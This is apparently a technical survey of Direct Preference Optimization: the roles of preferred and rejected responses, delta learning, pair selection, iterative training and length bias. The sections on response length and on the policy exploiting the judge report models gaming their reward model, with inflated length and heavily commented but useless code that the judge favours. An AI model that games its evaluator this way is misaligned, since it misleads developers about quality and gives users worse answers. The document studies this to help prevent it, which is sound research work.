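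$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO reweights the reference model by giving more probability to responses that appear more often among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. This holds even if the judge's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only three ways.

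| Response | Share of rejected responses | Share of preferred responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Fair | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Good | 10% | 20% | 2 |

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, π_l and π_ref cancel, so the trained policy matches the preferred column exactly and gives a good response 20% of the time. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the preferred responses limit what DPO can achieve. They also argue that the rejected responses often matter little. If neither bad nor terrible responses ever appear among the preferred ones, the ratio is zero for both, so it makes no difference which of them is used as the rejected response.

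But the limit depends on β. Developers commonly set β between 0.03 and 0.1, and β = 0.1 raises each ratio to the tenth power. The factor for a good response is then 1,024, and the optimal policy gives good responses 96% of the time, although they make up only a fifth of the preferred data. Real training stops long before this optimum, but the formula allows a model to surpass its preferred responses.

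Pan and colleagues also analysed training in which the preferred responses stay fixed while the current policy writes a fresh rejected response for every update. This turns out to be almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses:

1. The weight in DPO's gradient stays close to 0.5 while the margin is small.
2. With a constant weight, the pushes against the rejected responses cancel out on average. The policy wrote these responses itself, in proportion to their probabilities, and those probabilities always add up to 1:

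$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

3. Only the push towards the preferred responses remains, plus a small correction that pulls the policy towards the reference model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

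The second step requires the rejected responses to be ordinary samples from the current policy. If a judge picks the worst of several samples, as in most iterative DPO, bad responses are overrepresented and the pushes no longer cancel. They also stop cancelling once the policy has moved away from the version that generated the round's responses. The model can therefore still learn from the rejected responses in ordinary rounds.

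### Varying one side at a time

Pan and colleagues tested their analysis on the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from a mixture of models and ranked them by reward model score. They then ran DPO on pairs of responses from different ranks. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

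| Rank | Average reward | Win rate with this rank preferred over the worst | Win rate with the best preferred over this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −0.93 | 36.5% | – |
| High | −3.22 | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Medium | −4.18 | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Low | −4.90 | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | −8.54 | – | 36.5% |

Improving the preferred response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Changing the rejected response moved it by only 2.9 points, even though the average reward varied more across the rejected responses (by 5.3) than across the preferred ones (by 4.0). On 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the win rate rose from 15.2% to 20.9% as the preferred responses improved, but stayed between 19.2% and 20.9% when the rejected responses changed.

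A better preferred response also increases the difference in quality between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built datasets with identical preferred responses and different rejected ones.

| Average reward of preferred responses | Win rate with the smaller gap | Win rate with the larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 31.6% (gap 1.92) | 33.0% (gap 3.54) |
| −3.56 | 28.4% (gap 1.34) | 29.2% (gap 4.51) |

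Widening the gap added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. The higher-quality preferred responses with a gap of 1.92 also beat the slightly worse ones with a gap of 4.51, by 2.4 points.

Finally, Pan and colleagues compared DPO with further supervised fine-tuning on the best responses. Fine-tuning reached a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with the policy's own samples as rejected responses reached 37.6%, nearly the same, as the analysis predicts. Fine-tuning's win rate was also within a point of that of ordinary DPO with the worst responses as rejected. But fine-tuning did worse than ordinary DPO on other benchmarks, scoring 57.1 against 62.2 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 74.1 against 77.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The learning rates also differed, but these results suggest that the rejected responses contributed something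 the win rate hardly measures.

### Limits of the argument

The assumption that preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently rarely holds. When a judge compares two responses, an average one becomes the preferred response only if the other is worse, so the quality of each depends on the quality of the other.

The theory also ignores generalisation. According to one theorem, DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the comparisons. Likelihood displacement shows that this is false for real models, where the probabilities of all responses depend on the same weights. Shared weights also let a model learn a general direction from a pair, such as "be more specific", and apply it to responses that are better than either one in the pair.

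A single reward model also defined quality throughout. If it separates good responses from excellent ones more reliably than bad from terrible ones, the rejected ranks differ less in real quality than their scores suggest. Pan and colleagues defend their choice of reward model with a test on 10,000 prompts where it and an AI judge preferred different responses. Training on the reward model's choices gave better results. This shows that its scores are useful, but not that they are equally accurate at both ends of the scale.

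The quality of the rejected responses also had a small effect. On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose each time the rejected responses got worse, and rejecting the worst response gave better results than rejecting a high-ranked one on all five benchmarks. The Open Assistant results showed no such steady trend.

### Weak pairs can improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on preferred responses worse than its own, so the quality of those responses does not set a ceiling on the model's. They propose that the model learns from the difference, or delta, between the preferred and rejected responses.

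Their simplest experiment measured a response's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, so the model learned to add headings but not to stop at three. Reversing the pairs cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it.

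Geng and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. They took preferred responses from a small model and rejected ones from an even smaller model of the same family, and used no judge. The table compares these data with Tulu 3's original preference data, which include responses from models of around 70 billion parameters. Labelling the original data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000.

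| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tulu 3's original data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 and scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, so the trained model scored twice as high on that benchmark as the model that wrote its preferred responses. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of UltraFeedback responses from weaker models, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate responses, lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

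To explain this, Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Let α_0, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the correct classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. The useful signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

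With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, this is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The result is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student, because training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which points partly towards the correct answer. Training can still fail if the errors in that difference line up with the student's own, but Geng and colleagues show that this rarely happens when the classifier has many dimensions.

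### How both results can hold

The formula from Pan and colleagues is compatible with delta learning because it depends on the ratio between preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the model in the three-response example is stronger and gives a good response 40% of the time, a fair one 40% and a poor one 20%. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses would lower the share of good responses towards 20%. DPO with β = 1 instead multiplies the model's probabilities by the ratios, which raises that share to 56%.

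The experiments also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues doubled the starting model's win rate even when they trained it on pairs that preferred a low-ranked response to the worst one. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu 3 on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. If most of Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past that point, this would explain why widening the gap helped so little. However, the two teams used different scales, so their gaps can't be compared directly.

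The two studies still disagree about how much it helps to improve the preferred responses. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once these were as good as the starting model's own responses, whereas Pan and colleagues found that the win rate kept rising as the preferred responses' rank improved, up to the top rank. The benchmarks may explain part of the difference. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, replacing low-ranked preferred responses with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but between 0.9 and 6.1 on the other four benchmarks. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or programming. Excellent preferred responses may therefore help most when the goal is a more appealing chat style.

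Training on pairs in which both responses are very good can even harm a model. When Geng and colleagues trained Tulu 3 to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, it ended up worse than before. Both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely during training. A plausible explanation is that the rejected responses were much better than Tulu 3's own, so DPO trained it to avoid good behaviour.

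### When the pairs differ in more than quality

Delta learning also depends on what else distinguishes the two responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that if one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that separates the models also predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction p_r. A rule that looks only at bullet points then picks the preferred response with accuracy

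$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If a stylistic habit appears in 80% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones, a model can identify the preferred response 75% of the time by picking the one with the habit and guessing when both or neither have it. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the new pairs reinforce the same shortcut. When many models write both the preferred and the rejected responses, their habits partly cancel out.

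Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing DPO dataset, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models, and generated new responses using pairs of models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Training OLMo 2 1B on the original dataset raised its average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on responses from a single pair lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. Six other models of up to 8 billion parameters also gained less from single-pair data than from the original data, or got worse.

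Length was one obvious shortcut. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original dataset. The OLMo pairs had no such length difference but still performed poorly. On mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs. For two of the model pairs, it ranked a preferred response above a rejected one 83% and 100% of the time.

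They did not remove these features and train again, so the evidence linking them to poor performance is indirect. They also tried drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, which improved on single pairs for three of four trained models. Gemma 2 2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the gains remained well below those from judged data. The results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single pair of Qwen models matched the judged data on a larger OLMo model. The trained models, generators and prompts all differed between the studies, so a developer should test single-pair data before relying on it.

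Experiments on reasoning also raise doubts about which differences between the preferred and rejected responses a model learns from. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. The pairs covered all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers, including an incorrect answer preferred to a correct one. Every combination improved accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The model must therefore have learned partly from something other than the final answers.

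Developers have nevertheless used delta learning in a full-scale model. *Olmo 3* (2025) took responses that were no longer useful for training on their own and restored a learning signal by pairing them with much worse ones. According to Curci and colleagues, *Olmo 3* found that these pairs and AI-judged pairs complemented each other.

### What makes a rejected response useful

Choosing the right rejected response can raise scores by several points on tasks with checkable answers. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They fine-tuned each model on correct solutions by GPT-4o, then ran DPO with further GPT-4o solutions as the preferred responses. They varied only the source of the rejected responses, all of which failed at least one test.

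In all 18 configurations, rejected responses from smaller models worked better than the model's own failed solutions, even though those are the mistakes it actually makes. The 14-billion-parameter model's success rate was 59.7% when the rejected responses came from a model of its own size and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Mixing the two sources gave results in between. Smaller models also cost much less to run.

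The rejected responses had to be relevant to the task. When Cai and colleagues used random gibberish of the same length instead, DPO on the three larger models did little better than further fine-tuning on the preferred solutions. Failed code written for a different problem worked better than gibberish at every model size. They also generated eight candidates per problem from the same small model and chose among those that passed the same share of tests. Rejecting candidates that were unlikely under the reference model gave a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for likely ones.

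This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models learn most from plausible mistakes. One difference is the loss, since DPO, unlike unlikelihood training and CRINGE, can strongly penalise a response that is already unlikely. A nearly correct response may also share most of its code with a correct solution, so penalising it provides less useful contrast. Training against an unlikely response still risks the squeezing effect. Cai and colleagues also did not test open-ended dialogue, where no program can confirm that a rejected response is wrong.

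### Choosing a pair from many samples

The standard rule in iterative DPO is to pair the best of several samples with the worst. *RS-DPO* (2024) compared this rule with pairing the best sample and a random other one. Pairing best with worst gave consistently better results, and on MT-Bench, pairing best with random did not improve on the starting model. A randomly chosen rejected response is sometimes almost as good as the preferred one. Pan and colleagues cite the same experiments as showing that the two rules perform similarly, which understates the difference.

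However, the worst sample isn't always the right one to reject. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated up to 400 responses per prompt. They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) of the rewards for each prompt, then built pairs from responses at different points of this distribution. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct when the best of 400 samples was the preferred response.

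| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The lowest reward of all 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) | 49.1% |
| One below (μ − σ) | 48.3% |
| At the mean (μ) | 48.2% |
| One above (μ + σ) | 42.3% |
| Two above (μ + 2σ) | 28.4% |

Choosing a rejected response anywhere between the mean score and two standard deviations below it changed the result by less than a point, which fits Pan and colleagues' results. Outside this range, the choice mattered a great deal. When the rejected response was nearly as good as the preferred one, the training loss stopped falling, which suggests that the model could not distinguish them. Using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one produced the lowest training loss but a poor model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Such outliers may be bad in unusual ways, so a model can learn to avoid them without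 improving its ordinary answers.

This makes the best-against-worst rule less reliable as the number of samples grows. For normally distributed rewards, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n samples grows roughly as

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

With this rule, the win rate was 45.2% for 5 samples, 46.9% for 20, 43.0% for 60 and 42.0% for 400. The standard rule therefore seems safe with the 4 to 16 samples that Xu et al. and Dong et al. used in their rounds.

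For larger numbers of samples, Xiao and colleagues propose rejecting the worst of five random samples and preferring the best of all n. They use the worst of five to approximate a point two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below on average, but that is still within the range that worked well. With this rule, results for four models generally improved as n grew from 5 to 200, although gains slowed and one model's score fell slightly between 100 and 200. Using 200 samples instead of 5 means generating 40 times as much text, and the scores come mostly from a single benchmark, so many developers may decide the improvement isn't worth the extra computation.

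Recent work still pairs the best response with the worst, but adds safeguards. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a judge model to score several responses from 1 to 10, then pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairs were dropped if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to rely on length. For safety prompts, the best response also had to score above 3 and the score gap had to be at least 1, which excludes pairs of two bad answers.

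### Filtering and weighting pairs

Developers can also remove weak pairs from a finished dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) drops pairs in which the rejected response scores at least as high as the preferred one, because these pairs are probably mislabelled. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) discards pairs with low-quality preferred responses during training. A strict filter on preferred responses could remove useful data, because in delta learning they are often no better than the policy's own, but it could help when they are much worse. When Geng and colleagues took preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the only source far below the starting model, the gain was smaller than the gap predicted.

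Another option is to keep every pair and use the size of the gap. DPO with an offset, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, subtracts an amount Δ from the margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta\big)$$

The offset Δ is larger when a judge considers one response much better than the other. For a pair with a margin of 0.7, an offset of 0.5 raises the weight from 0.33 to 0.45, so training pushes the two responses apart for longer.

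Other researchers prefer smaller gaps. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that clearer prompts lead to better rejected responses, which keep pairs informative because the model can't separate the two responses so easily. This argument applies only once the model has begun to separate them, since every pair starts with the same weight. Xiao and colleagues' results also limit it, because the pairs with the smallest gaps trained the worst models.

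## What do further rounds of training add, and when do they stop helping?

A new round can change four things at once. The latest policy generates the responses. Developers may add prompts to cover a wider range of requests. They may retrain the judge, or have the model judge its own responses. They may also update the reference model, which lets the policy drift further from where it started. Many experiments change several of these together. For example, the second round on AlpacaFarm also tripled the number of prompts and used a new judge.

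In experiments that separate these changes, much of the gain comes from fresher responses. Later rounds usually add less and can make a model worse if it learns to get better ratings from the judge by writing longer answers.

### An open recipe

By 2024, the developers of Claude and Llama 2 had reported large gains from repeated rounds of training but had not released all their data and training details. In May 2024, Dong and colleagues published a recipe that others could reproduce. It starts from a version of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned themselves.

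The recipe repeats the round described earlier three times, each with 20,000 new prompts but the same reward model and reference model, then uses a validation set to choose which round's policy to keep. In principle, each round should retrain the SFT model on all the pairs collected so far. Dong and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time without worsening the results.

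| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6% | 74.2% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1% | 80.7% |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO on all three chat benchmarks, with no loss in mathematics. The comparison does not show why, because the offline model learned from a dataset collected in advance, while each round of iterative DPO used new prompts as well as fresher responses.

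### Which change matters most

*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the four changes one at a time, using a single pass of DPO to train Mistral 7B on about 60,000 pairs. PairRM is a small reward model.

| Prompts | Responses | Judge | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Other models' | GPT-4 | 20.4% | 14.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Other models' | PairRM | 20.8% | 13.6% |
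| UltraFeedback | The model's own | PairRM | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| Written by the model | The model's own | PairRM | 26.0% | 19.6% |

Replacing the judge made little difference, while using the model's own responses added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.0 on Arena-Hard. New prompts added about 2 points on each benchmark. The experiment swapped one judge for another, so it does not show what developers would gain by retraining a judge on each round's responses.

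*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests freshness more strictly. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabelled four datasets, including summaries and helpful dialogue. Offline training learned directly from the labelled pairs. Online training used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then compared new responses from the current policy at every step. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the margin towards a fixed target, and both kept the SFT model as the reference. Online training had no additional human information, yet it reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets.

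Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run and trained a fresh copy of the SFT model on them in random order. The prompts, responses, judgements and reference model stayed the same, so only the order differed. The shuffled pairs worked little better than ordinary offline data on most of the datasets, but they came close to online training on a dataset of Chatbot Arena conversations. Light shuffling did no harm, so responses need to be recent but not perfectly up to date.

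High-quality responses could not replace fresh ones. Offline training barely improved the SFT model when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, even though that policy was much better than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. When training only imitated the preferred response, shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. Freshness seems most important, then, when the loss also pushes down a rejected response, which fits the squeezing effect described earlier. These policies had 770 million parameters. Policies with 3 and 11 billion also did better with online training, but by a somewhat smaller margin.

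The benefit also depends on how often the starting model already writes good responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, used artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on a response's length. They varied how many responses the model wrote before training on them, with larger batches making the data staler. Fresher data gave clearly better results when the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, but made almost no difference when the reward favoured responses of average length.

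This suggests one reason why gains shrink over rounds. Early on, the judge may prefer responses that the model seldom writes, and each round makes them more common. Once the model writes them regularly, it learns less from fresh data.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that a model can be trained more than once on the same fresh responses. With PPO, eight updates on the same batch worked about as well as one. With a method that imitates the best of several samples, two updates worked better than one, but many more made the results worse. Reuse probably works better with PPO because it excludes responses that have become too unlikely under the current policy.

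The effect of updating the reference model is harder to isolate. Dong and colleagues improved their model while keeping the reference model fixed, so updating it is not essential. In mathematics training, however, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that when they did not update the reference model along with the policy, online DPO's solutions collapsed to very short ones and its reward fell.

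### How often to refresh the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues also varied how often the model generating the responses was updated. They trained the policy continuously while a separate copy generated the responses, and they replaced that copy with the current policy after every s updates. Offline DPO never replaces the copy, fully online DPO replaces it after every update (s = 1), and they call everything in between semi-online.

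All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For chat, a fixed reward model chose the best and worst responses to 1,000 real user prompts. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. The table shows the results of these separate runs, with GRPO as the reinforcement learning comparison. The two chat benchmarks used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
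|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 27.8% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | – | – | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 49.8% | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 50.4% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 54.3% | 58.1% |

For chat, refreshing every five updates achieved 85% of online DPO's gain over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 95% on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every ten updates did as well on AlpacaEval 2 but achieved only 39% of the gain on Arena-Hard. For mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates matched fully online training.

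Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 updates between refreshes too unstable for chat with their settings. Just 32 updates covered all their chat prompts, so the model would have trained on the same responses about three times before a refresh. A developer with more prompts might manage with longer intervals. Dong and colleagues saw gains with rounds of about 310 updates, each on a much larger batch. Much less frequent refreshes can therefore still help, but these results don't show how much more they would have gained from shorter rounds.

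Shen and colleagues tested shorter rounds directly by dividing a fixed number of pairs into more rounds. More rounds led to a higher peak score and more stable training, but the benefit became marginal as rounds got very short, and they settled on 20,000 pairs per round. They also updated the reference model after every round, so part of the gain may come from those updates.

Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, which used a small set of chat prompts, also shows that a model can improve a great deal without new prompts. The size of the improvement is less certain. An 8-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4 Turbo in 83% of comparisons has probably learned to produce what the AI judge rates highly as well as to write better answers. Its responses grew longer during training, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer responses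 higher.

### Gains and losses from round to round

The clearest round-by-round results for chat come from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds, using the model from each round as the reference model for the next. The first round used existing responses from a public dataset. The second and third used the model's own responses and added a length penalty.

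| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Average length in characters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 72.0% |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 | 73.7% |
| Round 2 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 | 66.4% |
| Round 3 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 65.8% |
| Round 3 without a length penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | – |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 11.7, 12.7 and 8.4 points in rounds one, two and three. Training for longer on the first round's data gave no significant improvement, so the later gains did not come just from more updates. The model still had room to improve after round three. Using the reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each prompt raised the win rate to 58.7%, which means the policy could already write better answers than it usually did.

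Other measures were less favourable. Mathematics accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 8 points after the first round. On Arena-Hard, a single round of DPO scored 22.1%, compared with 20.7% after three rounds with the length penalty and 18.1% without it. Someone using Arena-Hard or GSM8K might therefore have stopped after one round, although they would have continued training if they had looked only at AlpacaEval 2.

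The gains in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiment shrank with each round, to half a point in the fourth. Both experiments are short compared with Meta's work on a live chatbot, which went through fifteen versions.

### Longer and longer responses

Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues' model wrote responses about four times as long as at the start, an average increase of roughly 60% per round. They describe these responses as full of meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. The length-controlled win rate was 12 points below the uncorrected one, so length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

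The growth in response length starts with the reward model, which tends to score longer responses higher. Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt, and found 0.19 for UltraRM, a popular reward model, and only 0.06 for their own. Even a weak preference for length matters when training always treats the top-scoring response as preferred, because the next round starts from a slightly more verbose model and repeats the selection.

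Developers can correct for length bias in the judge's scores, in the loss or when choosing a checkpoint. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each character before choosing pairs. The penalty shortened the final model's responses by 42% and raised its length-controlled win rate from 31.3% to 38.1%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. They suspect that Arena-Hard rewards verbosity, though some of the missing text may have been useful.

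Liu and colleagues put the penalty into the loss by adding the difference in length to DPO's margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and α = 0.02. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the extra term is 2. At the start of a round, this cuts the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12, so the model learns little from a response that may have won because of its length. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88.

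Shen and colleagues took a less direct route. Let s_θ be the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and s_ref the same difference under the reference model. Ordinary DPO uses the margin β(s_θ − s_ref). Their method, AIPO, subtracts an additional share γ of s_ref and adds a likelihood term for the preferred response, with weight λ:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\gamma)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big) - \lambda\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

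Pairs receive more weight when the reference model already gives the judge's preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. For example, with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5, and reference log-probabilities of −80 for the preferred response and −120 for the rejected one, the starting weight is 0.88. If the judge had preferred the other response, the weight would be 0.12. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so this weighting often has the same effect as a length penalty, but it also reduces the weight of pairs on which the judge and the reference model disagree for other reasons.

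On Llama 3 8B Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for another iterative method trained with the same prompts and reward model. AIPO's responses were also slightly shorter. Both methods scored about 34% on Arena-Hard. Shen and colleagues also tested SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens to avoid rewarding length. It produced much longer responses than the other methods, so a correction designed for offline data may fail when the model trains on its own responses.

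Lanchantin and colleagues kept the loss unchanged and chose the checkpoint with the highest reward after correcting for length. This requires almost no extra work, but it only selects among models that training has already produced.

### Less varied samples and similar pairs

Preference training needs responses that differ in quality, but two samples from the same model are often similar. Shen and colleagues measured how close the preferred and rejected responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.86 for pairs generated by Mistral 7B and 0.64 for pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Mistral also assigned almost the same average log-probability per token to the two responses in its own pairs (−0.268 and −0.271), but not to those in UltraFeedback's pairs (−1.14 and −1.93).

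Similar pairs are harder for a judge to rank correctly. DPO still trains the model to favour one response over the other, and Shen and colleagues suspect that this leads the model to exploit superficial differences such as length. They did not test this explanation separately. In mathematics, some prompts provide no pair because the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped about half of their mathematics prompts for this reason.

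Training can make the problem worse by reducing variety. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO. They could not tell whether offline DPO had the same effect, because its training responses did not come from the current policy. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy did not reliably keep entropy stable.

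Training on recent responses seemed to keep likelihood displacement from building up in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. The preferred responses lost little probability, and adding a likelihood term brought no benefit, whereas Pang and colleagues had gained 11.3 points from such a term in their first round. This result does not cover refusals or other safety behaviour.

### When the policy exploits the judge

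Length bias is the easiest weakness of a judge to measure, but judges have others. Dong and colleagues trained a model with UltraRM as the judge and noticed that the judge may have favoured heavily commented code, which looked helpful but was useless to people. This model performed worse on most academic benchmarks, even though its training loss was lower. A low loss can mean only that the judge's preferences are easy to learn.

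Tang and colleagues could observe this effect directly because they used one model as the judge for training and a larger one to represent the true preferences. As the policy moved away from the SFT model, its true win rate rose and then fell, in both online and offline training. The judge also became less accurate as the online policy changed, because its training data contained no responses like the new ones.

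The best argument for retraining the judge between rounds is that a fixed judge can keep giving higher scores while the responses get worse. But Tang and colleagues kept their judge fixed, so they did not measure how long a retrained one would have delayed the decline.

### Exploration

Iterative DPO learns only from sampled responses, and these are mostly what the policy already tends to generate, so it may never find a good but unusual answer. Simple remedies include raising the sampling temperature, generating more responses, and drawing the two responses in each pair from different checkpoints, as Anthropic did for an early version of Claude.

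The formula for the best policy, which weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose one rare response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and β = 0.1. The rare response's weight is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model writes it once in 22,000 samples, the best policy would write it half the time. Yet a round with 16 samples for that prompt has only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of including it.

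One solution is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024. In each pair, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. XPO then adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i' \mid x_i)$$

where y′ are the reference model's responses. Minimising the extra term makes these typical responses less likely, which frees probability for others. The method treats unfamiliar responses as promising until a judge has compared them.

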